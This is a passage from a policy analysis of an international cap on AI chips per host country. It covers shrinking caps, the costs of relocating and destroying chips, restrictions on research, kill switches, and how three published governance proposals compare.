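New hosts could take some of the surplus, but even 193 hosts could hold only about 7 million chips after two years. A country that warehouses chips for another also becomes a host, unless the chips would be slow to bring back into use. Negotiators might slow their return by keeping the processors in one country and the networking equipment in another, though anyone planning a seizure could try to buy replacements in advance.

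Destroying the chips is more reliable but expensive. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, replacing 13.3 million H100s would cost around $415 billion, though newer chips provide the same capacity for less. Owners would expect compensation. Before the first reduction, while hosts still had an incentive to bargain in good faith, the parties would have to decide who would pay it.

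Faster enforcement could postpone the destruction. If training methods improve threefold each year, other states could keep the cap at 325,000 only by cutting the working time to a third each year, from 90 days to 30 and then 10. Because start-up takes another 14 days, the response time would have to fall from 104 days to 44 after one year, 24 after two and 17 after three. Moving from the moderate response described earlier to the fast one would achieve the first reduction, so excellent preparation would gain the parties about one year. Later reductions would depend almost entirely on locks or on forces that could act within days of a seizure.

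### Sudden jumps

A timetable for lowering the caps cannot allow for an unexpected discovery. Another advance as large as the transformer, with a 7.2-fold gain, would immediately cut the reference cap from 325,000 H100-equivalents to 45,000, and the pool would need 444 hosts. A host that still had 325,000 could finish the dangerous run in about 12 days of working time instead of 90.

Researchers still disagree about how large the jump from the LSTM to the transformer was. Ho and colleagues give a range of 3.3-fold to 45.7-fold, while Gundlach and colleagues put it at about 77-fold for the largest training runs of 2017. A 77-fold jump today would reduce the cap to about 4,200 chips.

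Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a more recent example. Epoch AI's review cites an estimate that early versions brought roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on some mathematics and science tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on three of its four measures sped up around the time these models appeared. Progress on the fourth, a set of unusual programming tasks, did not speed up, perhaps because the test gave models only five attempts and no outside tools. A jump can be large for some abilities and absent for others, so inspectors might miss it if they track the wrong ones.

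The transformer's advantage grew with scale, which is somewhat reassuring. A similar discovery might look modest in small tests and become dangerous only after somebody tried it in large runs, which the agreement would forbid or monitor. But a host that noticed its promise could run the first large test on the chips it seized.

A tenfold safety margin would keep the caps safe after a 7.2-fold jump in training efficiency, but ordinary progress of threefold a year would use up the rest of the margin within four months. The parties would have that long to remove chips only if they recognised the jump immediately.

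### The case for restricting research

The alternative is to slow the discovery of better training methods, much as the Iran deal limited work on better centrifuges. Slowing progress from threefold to 1.3-fold a year would extend the period in which 193 hosts are enough from one year to more than four. Extending it to ten years would require slowing progress to about 1.12-fold a year.

Scher and colleagues argue for such restrictions, although they say these are normally a bad idea. They worry about steady progress, which would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous, and about sudden jumps with little warning. They also fear that somebody might find a different approach to AI that needs far less computing. Even the strictest chip cap would offer almost no protection against that.

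Limits on compute may even encourage companies to look for better training methods. Lorica reports Anthropic's warning that companies facing a limit on pretraining would try to get more from reinforcement learning, and could use the waiting time to improve their training methods.

The draft treaty published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would restrict research on more efficient AI chips, approaches beyond machine learning, and better methods for creating frontier models. It would also restrict work on training methods for scattered or consumer hardware, which would otherwise make the caps harder to enforce. A research division would sort this work into controlled research, which governments must monitor, and banned research, which nobody may conduct, fund, teach or publish. The division could revise the categories as the field changed.

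Scher and colleagues think inspectors could check compliance because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview these people and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of secret research.

### Objections to the restrictions

The most familiar objection is that monitoring researchers threatens freedom. Governments could use this power against their critics, and people outside the system would find it harder to judge how dangerous AI had become. Scher and colleagues reply that uncontrolled development of superintelligence could concentrate power far more, and propose narrow authority and oversight by several countries. The law is also unsettled. American rules treat some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone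 thinks of it, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates freedom of speech. A 1979 case over a publication's plan to reveal how the hydrogen bomb works might have led to a ruling, but the government dropped it.

Forbidden work would also be hard to define. If much of the progress comes from better data, as Patel and Han found, inspectors would have to restrict collecting and filtering text, which many people do for harmless reasons. Automation would make enforcement harder still. Patel and Han report the argument that AI systems could improve data largely by trial and error, and a government that used such systems for secret research would need few of the human experts whom inspectors plan to interview.

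Secrecy could also weaken the caps. If researchers stopped publishing, other states would lose much of the evidence they needed to measure progress, while a host that broke the ban would keep its discoveries to itself. Researchers who obeyed the rules could report their results confidentially to an inspectorate, which would reduce this problem, but the parties would have to rely on the safety margin to cover discoveries by those who broke the rules.

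## How today's chips and three proposed distributions compare with the caps

The United States has about 110 times, and China about 15 times, as many AI chips as the reference cap would allow one host. Each of three published proposals for sharing control over AI would leave at least one host far above the cap. To be safe, other states would have to stop a seizure by that host within two to five weeks, or use locks that nobody has yet built.

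### How many chips there are, and where

Epoch AI estimates that buyers had received about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of them were running. The larger number suits a cap better, because a host could install delivered chips soon after a seizure. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts growth in the world's computing capacity at 2.6-fold a year. Extrapolating from 20 million at that rate gives a stock of about 50 million in late 2026. The pool of 20 million used so far is therefore about a year out of date, and a pool of all the world's chips would need 154 hosts in the reference case instead of 62.

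Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also uses a slightly different unit. It rates chips by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic, whereas the reference case uses 16-bit speeds, but for most chips the ratio to an H100 is the same either way. Most of its estimates have a margin of about 1.5-fold in either direction, and a similar margin on the total would put it between 33 million and 75 million.

Customs records give the best recent picture of where the chips are. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's older count of large clusters, from May 2025, gave the United States about the same share but put China at 15%. The two counts cover different things, so the lower figure does not prove that China's share has fallen. *The Compute Coalition*, a paper by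 Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, puts the European Union's share below 5%.

| Where the chips are | Share | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents, late 2026 | Multiple of the reference cap, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 14.4 million | 36 million | 111 |
| China | 10% | 2 million | 5 million | 15 |
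| All other countries | 18% | 3.6 million | 9 million | 28 |

The last row covers about 190 countries, so their average is far below the cap. But most of them have almost no AI chips, and a few have a great many.

The United States would be far above the cap under any plausible estimate of the world stock. Even if that stock were 33 million H100-equivalents, the country would have about 24 million, more than 70 times the limit.

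Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone has about a quarter of the world's capacity, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. That share would have been about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough to fill the allowances of 15 hosts. Google's chips may not all be in one country, since American companies often build abroad.

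### Single sites above the cap

Some buildings exceed the limit for a whole country. Epoch AI finds that by early June 2026, six American sites each had more than 325,000 H100-equivalents, and that the record capacity for a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The next table gives the capacity of some of the largest sites and the time each would need to complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run at the reference speed.

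| Site | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, United States | 1.1 to 1.5 million | 20 to 27 days |
| Meta Prometheus, United States | 760,000 (May 2026) | 38 days |
| New Carlisle, United States | 690,000 (March 2026) | 42 days |
| Stargate Abilene, United States | 510,000 (May 2026) | 57 days |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 280,000 (April 2026) | 104 days |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, China | 130,000 (January 2026) | 225 days |
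| Oracle Batam, Indonesia | 84,000 (May 2026) | 348 days |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 81,000 (November 2026) | 361 days |
| Start Campus Sines, Portugal | 32,000 (April 2026) | 2.5 years |

China's chips are a danger only if combined, since each of its two sites in the table is less than half the size of the cap. Malaysia's Nusajaya site, by contrast, was due to grow to 490,000 H100-equivalents in October 2026, which alone would put the country over the limit.

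Several countries will follow if companies build what they plan. Epoch AI projects 470,000 H100-equivalents for the Portuguese site in September 2027 and 2 million for OpenAI's site in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) at the start of 2028. Meta's Hyperion, in the United States, should have 3.7 million by then, enough to complete the dangerous run in eight days.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. That is less than half of today's reference cap, but the caps would fall as training methods improve. If methods improve threefold a year, the reference cap will be below 110,000 by early 2028.

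### How many chips would have to move

To meet the reference cap, the United States would have to give up about 35.7 million H100-equivalents and China about 4.7 million, which together make up about 40 million, or 80% of the world's stock. Their fate would depend on how many countries were willing to take some.

| Hosts, each at the cap | Chips they could hold | Chips to retire from a stock of 50 million |
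|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.9 million | 47.1 million (94%) |
| 20 | 6.5 million | 43.5 million (87%) |
| 62 | 20.1 million | 29.9 million (60%) |
| 154 | 50 million | none |

At the per-chip price of 16 H100s in 2025, replacing 40 million would cost about $1.25 trillion. By comparison, Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect companies and governments to spend almost $1 trillion on data centres worldwide in 2026. The real loss would be smaller because older chips have lost much of their value.

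Waiting makes the task harder because the stock of chips grows while the cap shrinks. If the stock grows another 2.6-fold in the next year and training methods become three times as efficient, there will be 130 million H100-equivalents and a cap of about 108,000, so the pool would need about 1,200 hosts. Broadcom, which makes AI chips for Google, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, Broadcom alone could fill the allowances of six new hosts every three months under today's cap.

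An agreement would therefore have to limit production from the start.

### Three proposed distributions

The MIRI draft would change the current distribution of chips least. Large data centres could stay where they are, so the United States would keep most of its 36 million H100-equivalents and China most of its 5 million. Any consolidation of smaller clusters would probably happen within each country.

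Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) instead proposes a joint project, modelled on Intelsat, to build AI that can do nearly all economically useful work. Intelsat was the intergovernmental organisation that ran the first global satellite network. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and the rest in the other founding countries. Forethought presents the proposal as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

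Forethought wants the project's training runs to be three or ten times larger than they would otherwise have been, but gives no number of chips. The largest runs of 2026 probably used around 10²⁷ FLOP, so a run ten times larger would take 10²⁸. To finish it in 90 days at the reference speed, the project would need about 3.2 million H100-equivalents. The American half would be 1.6 million, five times the cap. The other eight founders would have about 200,000 each if they shared equally, well below the cap.

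In Plan A, as Daniel Kokotajlo described it to 80,000 Hours, new data centres would be built in third countries, while the United States and China would put their existing chips under mutual audit. If those chips stayed in place and the world's stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the American share would fall from 72% to about 11% in two years. But the United States would still have 36 million H100-equivalents and could train just as fast.

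The third countries would also exceed the cap. One year of growth at the present rate would add 80 million H100-equivalents, so even with 20 third countries, each would receive 4 million. Plan A would need 247 third countries to keep each within the reference cap.

The response time that would make each distribution safe is the training time for 10²⁷ FLOP plus the 14 days assumed for start-up:

| Distribution | Largest host | H100-equivalents there | Training time | Other states must respond within |
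|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, today's chips | United States | 36 million | 20 hours | 15 days |
| MIRI draft, today's chips | China, the second largest | 5 million | 6 days | 20 days |
| Forethought, project of 3.2 million | United States | 1.6 million | 18 days | 32 days |
| Forethought, project of 20 million | United States | 10 million | 3 days | 17 days |
| Plan A, existing chips left in place | United States | 36 million | 20 hours | 15 days |
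| Plan A, 80 million new chips in 20 countries | Any third country | 4 million | 7 days | 21 days |

These training times are too short to be realistic for the biggest hosts. A training run updates the model's weights in many sequential steps, and adding chips can shorten the run only up to a point. Nobody could use 36 million chips efficiently for a 20-hour run. But an American government would not need them all, since a ninth of them could finish the run in about a week.

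All of these deadlines are shorter than the 44 days that even the fast response would take. At a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, every training time in the table would be under two days, and other states would have to respond within about 16 days, almost all of which is the assumed start-up delay.

### What the proposals use in place of a cap

None of the three distributions keeps its largest host small, so each needs some other protection against seizure. The MIRI draft provides for inspectors, sanctions and the threat of disruption. At first, a council of only the United States and China would govern the agreement, partly because Scher and colleagues want few enough parties to decide quickly. This works well when a third country breaks the rules, but the two council members would also be the two largest hosts, with 82% of the world's chips between them. If either seized the chips it hosts, the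 other would have to act against a nuclear-armed rival within 15 or 20 days.

Neither government may want to break out, and while that is so, it probably protects the draft better than any threat of attack. Scher and colleagues designed the draft for a world where leaders have concluded that superintelligence could kill everyone, including the people who build it. A government that believes this gains nothing by seizing its data centres. That belief could fail after an election or a coup, or if a scientist persuaded one leader that the problem of control had been solved, and the chips would still be in place in the numbers that make a seizure quick.

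The authors answer the worry that breakout may be too quick by pointing to verification and political will. These could well be enough for a small host country. For the United States, political will would have to mean that another country was ready to attack it within about two weeks, and it is hard to see which country would be.

Forethought addresses the largest host more directly. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, to guard against the United States taking over the centres once the project had succeeded. If the switches worked and one leader could use them alone, the response could take minutes, and the size of the American share would not matter. A leader could also misuse the switches in an unrelated quarrel, and Forethought sets out no rule for that.

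But the kill switches would cover only the project's own chips. Members would agree not to train frontier models elsewhere, but the United States would still have tens of millions of ordinary commercial chips, and nothing would physically stop its government from using them. The formula for the host cap counts these as chips outside the pool, and there are many times more of them than it would take to reduce the American allowance to zero. The switches would protect against a seizure only if every large data centre in the country had them.

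Forethought's plan for the weights may therefore matter more. The project would encrypt its models and divide the means of decrypting them among the nine founders, six of whom would have to agree to unlock them. An American government that defected would then have to begin with weaker models, even if it had plenty of chips. Forethought includes this plan on the condition that it is technically feasible, which it may not be, since the defector would control the chips that decrypt the models.

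Plan A is the only one of the three that uses geography to shorten the rival's response time. It gives the rival control of the kill switches and puts the sites in third countries. It would work best for future chips, which could be built with locks. The 36 million chips already in the United States have none, and putting sites in third countries does not make those chips easier to reach. The plan would protect against an American seizure only after engineers had fitted locks to the existing chips or their owners had retired them.

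Seizure by one of the third countries is less dangerous than it appears from the table. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China both stopped, the next closest developers might take a couple of years to catch up. Training methods improve threefold a year, so a developer two years behind would need nine times as much compute, and a host with 4 million H100-equivalents would take 66 days to complete the training run instead of seven. It is safer to treat any such lag as extra margin than to raise the cap.

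### Time, power and money

A cap would require far more relocation than any of these proposals, and the practical obstacle is construction time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Individual projects vary widely. OpenAI had the first phase of its site in Abilene, Texas, running in 13 months, while the American company Colt took six years to open a smaller one in Mumbai after buying the land.

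Because the cap keeps falling, delays this long would leave many new sites over the cap by the time they opened. Suppose Germany agreed today to host 325,000 H100-equivalents and started building. With threefold progress a year, the cap would be about 7,000 when the site opened. With 1.3-fold progress, the rate that might follow a halt to larger training runs, it would be about 130,000. Hosts would have to plan for the cap expected at opening, and many new buildings would be worth using for only a few years.

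The power requirement is large but not extraordinary. By December 2025 the Abilene site had about 250,000 H100-equivalents and just over 200 megawatts of computing equipment, so a host at the cap would need about 260 megawatts for similar chips. Less efficient chips would need much more power. Huawei's Horinger site has 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI. A host at the cap with such chips would need about 680 megawatts and $26 billion.

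Finding power for all 40 million surplus chips would be hard, because at Abilene's power use per chip they would need over 30 gigawatts outside the United States and China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a modern 100-megawatt site brings in nearly $200 million a month. At that rate, owners would lose about $64 billion a month in revenue if they had to switch off 40 million H100-equivalents before the new buildings were ready, though older chips earn less than new ones.

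Owners could avoid the idle time by keeping chips in place until the new sites opened, but then the largest hosts would remain over the cap for two or three years. As a compromise, owners could move the newest chips first, since they have the most capacity and the longest remaining life, and retire the oldest at their current sites.

Once a site is built, operating abroad can be nearly as profitable, because chips and servers make up most of a data centre's cost and have similar prices everywhere. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model, a one-year delay lowers the value of an American site by about 5.5%, enough to drop the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Without the delay, then, sites in Finland, Canada and India are worth at most about 5.5% less than an American one. If an agreement gave pooled sites priority for permits and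 grid connections, the cost of moving to such countries would be modest.

### Leaks and wars

Chips can also disappear on the way to a host or after they arrive. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz considers the gap consistent with large-scale smuggling in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. The $3.2 billion gap would buy about 100,000 H100s at 2025 prices. Smuggled chips become hidden chips in the country that receives them, and 100,000 would use up almost a third of that country's allowance.

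Malaysia has since tightened its rules under American pressure, requiring permits from 2025 to ship AI chips of American origin. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes servers that the sender had declared as electrical components and meant to send on to another Asian country. That seizure is tiny compared with the $3.2 billion gap, so it is little evidence of how much still gets through.

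The smuggling happened in an ordinary commercial market, though, where nobody inspected the buyer's building afterwards. In a pool, inspectors would have a list of every chip and would notice within days if a rack was missing. The weak points would be the journey and the period before inspectors arrived, so an agreement could require inspectors to travel with each shipment and to be in the new building before the first chip arrives.

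The risk of war is harder to reduce through inspections. Iran has publicly threatened OpenAI's site in the UAE, and Iranian drones have already hit Amazon's. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf cost $5 million for $100 million of cover, 19 times the price before the fighting. They calculate that a short war would leave a site in the UAE worth about 1.7% less than an American one, and a prolonged war about 7.8% less.

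These losses would probably not deter owners, but those setting a cap also have to consider who might seize the chips, not only who might destroy them. An invader might capture a site in a dangerous region, or a faction that the agreement didn't cover might take over the host's government. Spreading the pool limits the damage. If 154 hosts were all at the cap, losing any one would remove less than 1% of the world's chips, and whoever captured that host's chips would have only enough for a run that took 90 days.

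Exposure to attack raises the insurance premium, but it could also justify a higher cap, provided that the states able to attack belong to the agreement.

### Would the largest holders agree?

The United States would go from holding 72% of the world's AI chips to holding 0.65% of a pool of 50 million. No American government has shown any sign of wanting this, and much current advice is against it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the countries that host data centres will shape who controls AI and what values it contains, and they want most of the capacity to remain in democracies. They do support spreading it among allies, since even the United States cannot build everything alone, but that would move far fewer than 99% of American chips abroad.

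Forethought accepts the same political limit. It gives the United States 52% of the votes and half of the data centres because it thinks no proposal can succeed unless American leaders see it as in their interest. It lists possible incentives, such as shared costs and a secure supply of chips, and threats partners could make, such as refusing to supply the machines that print advanced chips. It suggests that the threats need not be very credible, because the United States would have to give up so little to join the project. Under a cap it would have to give up nearly everything, so both the incentives and the threats would have to be much stronger.

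China might find a cap easier to accept than the United States would, even though China would lose 94% of its chips. It now has about one chip for every seven in the United States, and under equal caps the two countries would have the same number. For the same reason, American negotiators would see the cap as giving up their lead in return for a promise.

Moving chips abroad would take less from their owners than it might seem. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that a company with its headquarters in one country may build its data centres in another, as the large American cloud companies commonly do. Google could move its chips to Finland or Canada and still keep them and the income from them. The American government would lose the power to seize them, which is the purpose of the cap. It might accept that loss if China gave up the same power at the same time, with inspectors confirming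 each step. But the United States starts so much further above its cap that equal steps would bring China to its own cap long before the United States reached its limit.

Scher and colleagues admit that even their much milder draft would make the United States lose its lead and would hurt industry and financial markets, but they think racing towards superintelligence would be worse. That argument supports a cap only if the danger of seizure is large enough to justify the additional harm, and a government that trusted itself never to seize its own chips would not think it was.

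### Which states could host at all

A host needs a few hundred megawatts of spare electricity and a government that will admit inspectors. Other members must also be willing and able to stop its chips by force. If nobody would attack a nuclear-armed state, its cap is zero, which rules out the United States and China, where most of the chips are, as well as the United Kingdom, France and India.

That leaves six of the ten countries in the financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues: Australia, Canada, Finland, Germany, South Korea and the UAE. Three more of Forethought's founders have no nuclear weapons: Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Malaysia, Indonesia and Portugal already have large sites. These 12 countries are this report's shortlist, and many others might qualify. Together, the 12 could hold only 3.9 million H100-equivalents at the reference cap, about 8% of today's stock.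 If the members could respond to a seizure in any of them within the 44 days of the fast case, the total would rise to 11.7 million.

Several countries would start with almost nothing. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major AI site in operation in Australia or South Korea, and Europe's large publicly reported sites together appeared to have less computing power than the one at New Carlisle. Malaysia, however, would probably have to give up chips.

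Political concerns would rule out some candidate hosts, however much power their grids could supply. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of its proposed founding members, despite Taiwan's central role in chip manufacturing, to make China more likely to join. Putting some of the pool's sites in Taiwan would also make China less likely to join, and would risk their capture in an invasion.

Nine of the 12 are also allies or close partners of the United States. Chinese negotiators would ask what happens if those nine seize their chips together with American encouragement. Together the nine would hold 2.9 million H100-equivalents, enough to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in ten days, and an attack on any of them could bring the United States into a war. To satisfy China, the parties could set one cap for the whole bloc, which would leave each of the nine with about 36,000 H100-equivalents. Or they could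 find hosts that neither power could count on, but only the UAE, Malaysia and Indonesia on the shortlist come close.
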